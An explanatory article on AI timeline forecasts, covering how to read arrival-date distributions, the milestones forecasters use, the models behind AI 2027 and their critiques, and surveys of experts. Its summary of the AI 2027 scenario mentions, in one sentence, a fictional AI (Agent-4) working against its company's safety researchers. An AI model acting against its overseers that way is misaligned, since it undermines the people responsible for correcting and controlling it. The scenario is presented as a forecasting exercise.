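# Fast Scenarios and Median Forecasts of When Transformative AI Will Arrive

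## Arrival dates, probability distributions and scenarios

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. Most of the debate is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, though writers set the threshold differently. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts AI as transformative if it has doubled the global rate of technological progress or left half of all people permanently unemployable. Forecasts vary widely. Ord cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. At the late end, he cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, who gives even odds that AI will have fully automated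 remote work by 2045.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the source of one of the best-known early dates. It is a month-by-month story in which, in December 2027, a fictional American company builds AI that far outdoes the best humans at every cognitive task. Many readers took that year as a prediction, but in the first footnote the five authors wrote that their median arrival date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) was somewhat later than the story's, and that the story showed "something like our mode". They thought superhuman AI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than before, which is consistent with the story because the most likely single year can be earlier than the median.

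### Reading a timeline distribution

A forecaster who doesn't know what year a milestone will arrive can still estimate the probability of each year. The full set of those probabilities is a timeline distribution. Here is an invented example for an unnamed milestone, as a forecaster might have estimated it at the end of 2026.

| Year | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
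|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 13% | 39% |
| 2030 | 11% | 50% |
| 2031 | 8% | 58% |
| 2032 | 6% | 64% |
| 2033 | 5% | 69% |
| 2034 | 4% | 73% |
| 2035–2044 | 17% | 90% |
| 2045–2064 | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2028. (The 17% near the bottom covers ten years, so each of them gets less than 2%.) The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, which the right-hand column puts at the end of 2030. The mean is the average of all the years, weighted by probability, and comes to about 2034 if the two long rows are taken at their midpoints. The 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival has a 10% chance to the date by which it has a 90% chance, here from the end of 2027 to the end of 2044, and leaves a 20% chance that the milestone falls outside it.

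In the table, 2028 is the most likely year for the milestone to arrive, yet the chance that it will have arrived by the end of that year is only 26%. A forecaster can therefore say both that 2028 is the likeliest year and that the milestone probably won't have arrived by the end of 2028. The mode is more likely than any other single year, but it can still be much less likely than all the later years combined.

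The mean needs more care than the other numbers because it depends heavily on the latest dates in the table. If the forecaster moves the last 10% of the probability a century later, to 2145–2164, the mean rises by ten years, to about 2044, while the mode, the median and the 80% interval do not change. If the forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, the mean is not finite, but there is still a median as long as the probability of "never" is below half.

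Real forecasts look much like the invented one. Ord reproduces a distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, held earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It had a mode of 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, a median of 2030, and an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for a somewhat different threshold, is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away.

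The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a post in which the group behind the scenario corrected several news reports, lists the April 2025 median forecasts for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. The footnote's "somewhat later" therefore covered a gap of at most a year for Kokotajlo and at least three years for Lifland. The group's wording about the mode has varied. A November 2025 note in the foreword to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* gives 2027 as the team's modal year, but in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team saw it as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal one. His looser wording is probably safer to rely on, since five people's distributions need not peak in the same year.

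### Forecasts, scenarios, targets and conditions

Strictly speaking, a forecast gives a probability for every date, while a scenario describes one concrete, dated path. A forecast can give full coding automation a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, but a scenario's writer has to decide whether it arrives and when. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that vague statements are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give other people something to disagree with, so he and his coauthors aimed for as much plausibility as that level of detail allowed. For instance, they had to give their fictional AI particular goals, and he recalled putting the chance of those exact goals at maybe 10% or 20%. A story with a dozen such choices will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, even if its writers judged each one sensibly.

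A dated scenario also doesn't have to be a prediction. *AI 2027* was meant as one, with predictive accuracy as its stated goal. The AI Futures Project introduced its next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In that scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the American and Chinese governments hold it back. The thirteen years between the two titles therefore do not represent a change in the group's forecast.

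A target is a date that a company aims for. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company had an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and might fail at it completely. (*Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (HotNews.ro, 2026) relays the remark from The Guardian.) A target is decent evidence of where a company will spend its money, and weaker evidence of what its staff think possible. It doesn't include a probability of success, and Altman didn't give one for this goal.

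Some forecasts are conditional, meaning that they hold only if a stated event does or doesn't happen. In *Timelines Forecast*, the research supplement behind AI 2027's dates, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assumed no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption to supply chains. Such conditions are easy to overlook, and they can matter a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 if nobody slows down, a 30% chance that somebody does, and only a 10% chance of arrival by that date if so. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, which is 45%. The conditional median therefore falls before the end of 2030 and the unconditional median after it, although the forecaster's view of the technology is the same in both cases.

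The group's most recent forecast is also conditional. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They evidently take the possibility of a slowdown seriously, since they urged the industry in the same post to pause or pace itself.

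### The milestones

Forecasters are often predicting different events, although the discussion above assumes they are predicting the same one. In its technical work, the AI Futures Project now mostly uses narrower milestones instead of the term AGI.

The least demanding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Human engineers may still contribute something at that stage.

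The Superhuman Coder (SC), which was the headline milestone in 2025, comes above the AC. An SC can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later simulation of AI progress, an SC on its own matches what the company's coders would produce if they were all as good as the best one, each worked thirty times faster, and there were thirty copies of each. An AC only has to match the company's actual coders working without AI, which is a far lower bar.

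The Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, can also do the rest of the research job, above all what the group calls research taste, which means choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. Lifland and colleagues put the threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The definition has changed since AI 2027, which described a SAR as an SC extended to every cognitive task in AI research. The AI Futures Project later dropped the requirement of thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold numbers, and now requires only that a SAR match a project staffed with researchers as good as its best. The group's SAR forecasts from 2025 and 2026 therefore refer to different milestones.

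Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or outperforms the leading human experts on almost every cognitive task, including those in law and accounting as well as machine learning. The group's working test is whether such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it were placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

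The choice of milestone can change a single forecaster's date by years. At the end of December 2025, Lifland's median for an AC was the middle of 2032. A few weeks later, his median for TED-AI was January 2035, two and a half years later than his AC date. The gap can be much larger in surveys. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. It is hard to see why automating an occupation would take another 69 years once machines do every task in it better than people. Much of the gap must therefore come from the wording of the question, which is a reason to be cautious about both dates.

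Matching dates can also mislead, because they may refer to different milestones. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, has a median of 2032 for AI automating more than 99% of AI research and development. Lifland's 2032 date covered only the coding part of that work. Kwa also built his model so that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, which means human researchers are never completely replaced in it.

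Disagreement between forecasts is easier to trust when they share a milestone. Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, reports three medians for the SC: 2028 from Nikola Jurkovic, 2030 from Lifland, and 2033 from FutureSearch, the forecasting company that Schwarz wrote for and that contributed to the same supplement. Those five years reflect a real difference of opinion about how hard the remaining problems are, though every model-based forecast had 2027 among the most likely years. The eighteen years between Amodei's 2027 and Erdil's 2045 are much harder to interpret, because the two forecasts use different milestones and different statistics. Amodei named the years he thought most likely for AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything, while Erdil gave a median for the automation of remote work.

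### What happens in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Five people wrote it: Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' drafts in a livelier style. The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary jobs. A fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would with human effort alone. In February 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2, the learned numbers that define the model. A month later Agent-3 reaches the SC milestone. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies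 of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only about four times faster, because extra coding labour has diminishing returns and other parts of the work become bottlenecks. Each generation then helps to build the next. OpenBrain reaches the SAR milestone in August, and by September Agent-4 is making algorithmic progress about fifty times faster, while the company's safety researchers collect signs that it is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and a joint committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down when a Chinese rival is two months behind. In the ending where OpenBrain races on, it has artificial superintelligence in December 2027, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

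## How forecasters build a distribution of arrival dates

Forecasters usually derive the probability for each year from other estimates. The more detailed forecasts start from a few quantities that are easier to estimate than the date, such as how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving and how capable it has to become to count as transformative. The forecaster gives each quantity a range. A computer then draws one value from each range, works out the arrival date that follows, and repeats this thousands of times. If 12% of the runs give an arrival date in 2029, the model's probability for 2029 is 12%. Most forecasters then adjust the result by judgement, because every model leaves things out.

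The forecast behind AI 2027 is a good one to examine because Lifland and Jurkovic published their inputs and code, and other people looked for faults in both. The pair built two models of when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive.

### The time-horizon model

The simpler model extends a trend that METR had measured. METR times skilled humans on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. If an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take humans an hour. Horizons had been growing exponentially since 2019, so a forecaster can estimate how many more doublings it would take to reach an SC and how long those will take.

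These were the inputs in April 2025, with 80% intervals in brackets. Task lengths are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon an SC needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
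| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that it is faster than exponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that it is slower | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The 15 minutes was METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In METR's data, the doubling time was about seven months since 2019 and about three and a half months since 2024, though the faster figure rested on only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a value between the two.

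The forecasters disagreed most about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real work and the best humans had set the completion times. METR's tasks and testers didn't meet that standard, so he raised the requirement to ten years. His interval extends to 1,200 years, which suggests that nobody knew what the requirement should be.

With plain exponential growth, the time needed in one run is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, which is log₂(required horizon ÷ starting horizon). In a run with Jurkovic's middle values, an SC needs a horizon of 250 hours, 1,000 times the starting 15 minutes. That takes about ten doublings at 4.5 months each, or 45 months from March 2025, so the horizon is long enough in December 2028. The AI needs four more months to become fast and cheap enough, but a company has the model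 about a month before the public does, so the run ends around March 2029. With Lifland's ten-year requirement, the horizon has to grow 80,000-fold, which takes a little over 16 doublings, and the run ends around July 2031.

Yet the model's median was 2027 for both forecasters. Two accelerations, which the hand calculation leaves out, account for most of the difference.

The growth shape is one of them. In the faster-than-exponential runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first three take 4.5, 4.05 and about 3.6 months. Ten doublings take 29 months instead of 45, and Lifland's sixteen take 37 instead of 73. The argument for this shape was that the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems smaller, at least for humans, than the step from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

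The simulation also accounts for AI's own contribution to research. Lifland estimated that AI would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster by the time a superhuman coder (SC) exists, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times. The simulation raises the speed gradually towards that level, so growth is faster than exponential even in the runs labelled exponential.

### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

Lifland put more weight on the other model, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems that METR built. He and Jurkovic first estimated when AI would score about as high on it as the best humans do in eight hours. A curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close each gap.

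Lifland's middle estimates were 18 months for handling much longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working from vague instructions without automatic feedback, 1.4 for juggling several projects, 1.7 for skills specific to AI companies, 6.9 for speed and cost, and 5.5 for anything he had not thought of. The FutureSearch forecasters allowed about 18 months for working without automatic feedback and 15 for anything unforeseen, which explains much of why their date is later.

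The evidence for some of these numbers was thin. For the feedback gap, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges, had OpenAI's o3-mini do the arithmetic, and kept the answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right. He was open about this, and he probably couldn't have done much better in early 2025, but the precision of the final output can obscure how much of it rests on guesses.

### From the models to a final forecast

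The table gives the April 2025 results for the SC, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

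The bottom row is the one each forecaster actually believed. Lifland's models had medians of 2027 and 2028, and he moved his own to 2030. The stated reason was influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the wider economy, and he published no calculation for the step. Looking back in August 2026, he described it as an instinct to allow for unknown unknowns and said he was glad he had followed it. (By November he expected an even broader milestone in 2027, so the models' original dates may yet turn out to be the closer ones.)

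In all three columns, judgement moved the median later by a year or more. Someone who quotes a timelines model's output as its maker's forecast is therefore often quoting a date the maker thinks is too early.

### The dispute over the growth curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the code and the reasoning behind it, mainly objecting to the faster-than-exponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon an SC needs. One reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, 60 billion times shorter. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and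 the median was 2035.

The physicist also objected that the 10% and the starting horizon were both fixed numbers with no range, although the results depended heavily on the 10%. METR's recent data also did little to support this curve in particular, because a few fast doublings since 2024 fit many curves, including an ordinary exponential that had become steeper.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and paid the critic a $500 bounty. He dropped one of the arguments for accelerating growth, and conceded that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary and that a graph they had promoted on social media did not represent the model's typical runs. He still considered accelerating growth plausible, because an AI that can do a hundred-year task probably needs to learn little more to do a thousand-year one. He also argued that the conclusion did not depend on it, since the model with no built-in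 acceleration still gave an SC more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

Both seem to have been partly right. The curve was a poor basis for a median because it could produce an early date from almost any input. But the scenario's important claim was that 2027 was a serious possibility, and a 10% chance is enough for that.

Lifland had already revised both models in May without announcing it. His time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research effort, which added 13 months in one model and 8 in the other. Putting a range around the fixed 10% added only about a month to each median, but that is a weak test of the critic's complaint because the new range still relied on the same type of curve.

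A coding error in the simulation made the median about nine months too early. The simulation was supposed to raise the research speed-up smoothly from its starting value to its value at the SC. With a starting speed-up of 1.1 and a final one of 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87. The code produced 3.06 because it omitted a step that subtracts 1 before the calculation and adds it back afterwards. The modellers disclosed the error in December 2025 and added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

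### The AI Futures Model

The same month, the group replaced both models with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model, which covers the approach to full coding automation and what happens afterwards. Its target is the Automated Coder (AC), a less demanding milestone than the SC. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, the improvements moved the group's results roughly three to five years later.

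The main change was in modelling how AI speeds up its own development. The April models applied a speed-up that grew along a preset path, while the new one simulates a feedback loop. At each step, it combines human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour. That labour, along with computing power and skill at choosing good experiments, determines how fast software improves. Better software raises what the group calls effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which automates more of the coding in the next step.

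The modellers still had to decide how much effective compute an AC requires. At first they used METR's time horizons, so the old difficulty remained. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed two weaknesses of this approach in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate, which can change the answer enormously.

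Events during 2026 made the first weakness more obvious. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software skills had come to look much too conservative within weeks. Early in the year, the best measured model succeeded about half the time on five-hour tasks, and the historical trend pointed to tasks of a little under 20 hours by December. Results from real work were quite different. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. Their 50% horizon on those tasks was therefore a few hours at most, shorter than the benchmark figure from the start of the year.

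The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats this as a reason to distrust all of these forecasts. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had projected. His objection to the level of the measured horizons is strong, but his objection to their growth is weaker, at least at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice that long, so the horizon at roughly that success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

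### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the modellers added two other ways to locate the AC. They prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. They extrapolate the uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means AI gives no speedup.

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2 and the uplift when the AC arrives at 20, and assumed that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028 on these inputs.

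This is much less sensitive to the choice of threshold than the April 2025 time-horizon model, in which going from Jurkovic's requirement to Lifland's delayed the date by 28 months. Replacing the uplift of 20 with 32, the full model's median at the AC, delays the date by only three or four months.

The method's weak point is its estimate of the present uplift. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but suspected that this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, but people tend to overestimate how much such tools help them. Kokotajlo's simple calculation ends in May 2029 with METR's 1.2 and in September 2027 with Anthropic's 4. Better measurement could settle the present uplift, which gives this method an advantage over asking what horizon is enough, a question that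 may have no answer.

In the revenue method, the modellers fitted a curve relating the leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' capability, and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the AC. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. Of the three methods, the AI Futures Project gives the most weight to uplift.

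All three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some reason for confidence, but less than it would be if the same three people had not chosen the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had already seen the result of the simple uplift calculation when he set his uplift inputs.

They shared a model, but their final forecasts were far apart. Kokotajlo's median for the AC was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, and his interval ran to January 2050. Lifland's median was January 2030, and his interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Each had adjusted the model's output differently. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Lifland allowed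 for undiscovered mistakes, though less than he had in 2025, and for the possibility that a shortage of training data would slow progress.

### Filtering the runs in November 2026

Three months later the group compared runs of the same simulation with new evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, mostly because of AI. From this estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that level by November.

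They didn't have time to rebuild the model, so they kept only the runs that matched. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in those runs was February 2027. When they also required the speed-up in May to be 1.2, the median moved later, because growth between the two points was then slower than in most of the matching runs.

This method is reasonable in an emergency, but fragile. When the evidence falls in the far tail of a model, the runs that match it are the ones with unusual inputs, and the model itself may be wrong in a way that no inputs would fix. The group looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion, so they compared the result with several simple extrapolations that don't use the full simulation. One extended the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line and gave July or September 2027. Another extended the share of research tasks that Anthropic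 says it has automated and gave late 2027. A third, based on the uplift that staff report, gave the middle of 2028.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because much of the evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out, hardly anyone else can judge how convincing the data were. METR's range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times.

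### When every input is at its median

The straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives two dates, July and September 2027, because the forecasters ran it both with single values for the inputs and with ranges. The difference between the two methods can be much larger than two months.

A run with every input at its median usually won't end at the median date. Suppose an AI has two gaps left to close, and each will take 1, 6 or 36 months with equal probability. The median for each gap is 6 months, so the run with median inputs takes 12 months. The nine equally likely combinations total 2, 7, 7, 12, 37, 37, 42, 42 and 72 months, so the median total is 37 months, about three times as long. The median is higher because a single 36-month delay is enough to make the total large, and with two gaps there are two chances of getting one.

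The example overstates the difference a little because it treats the gaps as independent. If a difficult first gap always meant a difficult second one, only the totals 2, 12 and 72 would be possible, and the median would be 12 after all. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed their gaps were partly correlated, so their models fall between the two cases. In a simulation with feedback loops, the difference can also go the other way, because some combinations of inputs speed each other up.

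The same problem affects anyone who adds up Lifland's seven gaps from the benchmarks-and-gaps model. His middle estimates add up to 42.5 months, but the median of the total is longer. A single run with median inputs has no spread. The AI Futures Model's website shows one such run by default, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* criticizes several newspapers for comparing that run's date with the most likely year from the older forecast.

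### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys collect the views of many people, most of whom have never built a simulation. In 2022 and again in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers who had published at the leading AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The individual answers, which Forethought reproduces, vary widely, and the combined forecasts have 80% intervals that stretch from years to centuries. The expected wait fell by about 30% between the two surveys.

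In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and teachers, and "task" of something a computer already does. The wording affected the median far more than the year that passed between the surveys did.

The survey is better evidence of AI researchers' great uncertainty as a group, and of their shift toward earlier dates, than of any particular date. It predates most of the evidence in this section, including all of METR's time-horizon measurements, so 2047 is not a reliable guide to what AI researchers think now.

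Forecasting platforms can reflect news within days, which surveys cannot. On Metaculus, where anyone can submit and revise forecasts, the average predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. Ord notes that the community's combined distribution is still very broad. Because contributors read the same reports and one another's forecasts, a thousand of their forecasts provide much less information than a thousand independent ones.

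### The range of individual views

The table lists some individual forecasts. The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | AI that can replace a company's researchers (SAR) | Median 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
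| Toby Ord | AI able to take over the world and double the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 years to over 100 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The first two date from November 2026, when Lifland's median for a SAR moved forward from about 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows AI closely, agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would still be surprised if nothing close to a SAR had appeared by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed down.

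Alexander helped write AI 2027, but his own median, given in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, is seven years after the scenario's date. He expects AI's ability to work on long tasks to reach human level near the early end of his range. He leaves room for later dates in case AI's current weaknesses are hiding another one, such as an inability to keep learning on the job.

Dario Amodei's expectation of 2026 or 2027 belongs at the early end. A month after giving it, he added that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's prediction precise enough to test, and gave it around a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027. He wrote before METR's report on Anthropic, so the figure is a well-informed sceptic's estimate at the time and may not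 be his current view.

Ord gave his reasons for a later median in Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July. AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many more layers of ability remain beyond them. Spending on computing power can't keep growing at its recent rate, partly because companies achieved some of that growth by diverting chips from other uses. The biggest recent advances came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer and reward the AI for getting it right. An AI learning to run a café has no such check and would have to learn by running many cafés badly. Even so, Ord would not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

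His argument about checkable answers seems to be the important one, because it explains how two people can look at the same benchmark results and forecast arrival dates decades apart. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expect human-level AI before 2030 tend to forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but someone can also expect rapid benchmark progress and still have long timelines if they think the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, which Erdil co-founded. More benchmark results won't settle that disagreement, but measurements of how much real research AI can do without help might. AI companies have only recently begun to publish such measurements.

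### What the forecasts assume away

Part of the remaining spread comes from events that some forecasters exclude and others count. The April 2025 models left out catastrophes, deliberate slowdowns and supply disruption, but they did include an economic limit. In these models, computing power grows at half its earlier rate from 2029 because companies can't keep raising their spending so quickly.

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model was less clear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. The AI Futures Project then admitted that its documents had implied they did, while some of the authors had been assuming there would be no such slowdowns. All its forecasts since then have assumed that the world develops AI as fast as is technically feasible. If a government restricts training in 2027 and no SAR appears, that will not make the November forecast wrong.

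Respondents to the survey of AI researchers also had to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, and to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. Adoption can take a long time. Alexander gives even odds that at least ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them.

Ord says that one of the most common mistakes in the field is forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen. His median of 2038 presumably includes the chance that war, regulation or public opposition causes delays, and his milestone differs from Lifland's. Some of the eleven-year gap between their medians would therefore remain even if they agreed completely about the technology.

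## Why the most likely year comes before the median

In most published timeline distributions, the probability rises quickly to an early peak and then declines slowly over decades. The main reason is that work can't take less than zero time, but it can take many times longer than anyone expected. If a forecaster expects a problem to take two years, it can be solved at most two years early, but it could be solved ten years late.

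Uncertainty about the pace of progress has a similar effect. Suppose a milestone is four years away at today's pace. It will arrive two years early if the pace turns out to be twice as fast, and four years late if it turns out to be half as fast. A forecaster who thinks those two errors are equally likely already has a lopsided distribution of dates.

### The log-normal distribution

Lifland and Jurkovic used log-normal distributions for most of their uncertain inputs, and these are a common way to describe waiting times. If a wait is log-normal, its logarithm follows an ordinary bell curve, with a mean called μ and a standard deviation called σ. The wait is then as likely to be more than twice the median as it is to be less than half of it. The probability density at time t is

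f(t) = exp(−(ln t − μ)² / 2σ²) / (t σ √(2π))

The table gives the main results and an example with a median wait of 4 years and σ = 1. Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | exp(μ − σ²) | 1.5 years |
| Median | exp(μ) | 4 years |
| Mean | exp(μ + σ²/2) | 6.6 years |
| Chance of arrival by the mode | Φ(−σ) | 16% |

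For a forecast made at the end of 2026, the most likely arrival date is the middle of 2028, the median is the end of 2030 and the mean is the middle of 2033. The 80% interval runs from 1.1 to 14.4 years after the forecast. The milestone has only a 16% chance of arriving by the middle of 2028, even though that is the most likely date.

The density peaks early because it has t in its denominator. In the example, a wait of one to two years and a wait of eight to sixteen years each have a 16% chance, because each range spans a doubling and both are the same ratio away from the median. But the later range spreads its 16% over eight years, so each of those years gets only about 2% on average.

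The gap between the mode and the median grows quickly with uncertainty. If the median stays at 4 years and σ falls to 0.5, the mode is 3.1 years and the chance of arrival by then is 31%. If σ rises to 1.5, the mode is five months, with a 7% chance of arrival by then, and the mean is over 12 years. A forecaster who becomes less certain without changing the median therefore gets an earlier most likely date, which is a good reason not to treat an early mode as a sign of confidence that AI will arrive soon.

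People usually quote the mode as a calendar year, and the chance of arrival by the end of that year is a little higher than by the middle. In the example, the chance is 16% by the middle of 2028 and 24% by the end.

### The shape of real forecasts

The early part of Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for top-expert-level AI is close to this example, with a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, the modal year. In Forethought, Toby Ord describes this distribution in waiting times, with a 10% chance of arrival within one year, a median of four years, and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years.

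The late side of Kokotajlo's forecast is longer than it would be in a log-normal distribution. The median wait is four times the wait at the early end of the 80% interval, and the wait at the late end is more than six times the median. In a log-normal distribution the two ratios would be equal, and the interval would end after about 16 years. Kokotajlo evidently leaves room for long stalls in AI progress as well as ordinary delays.

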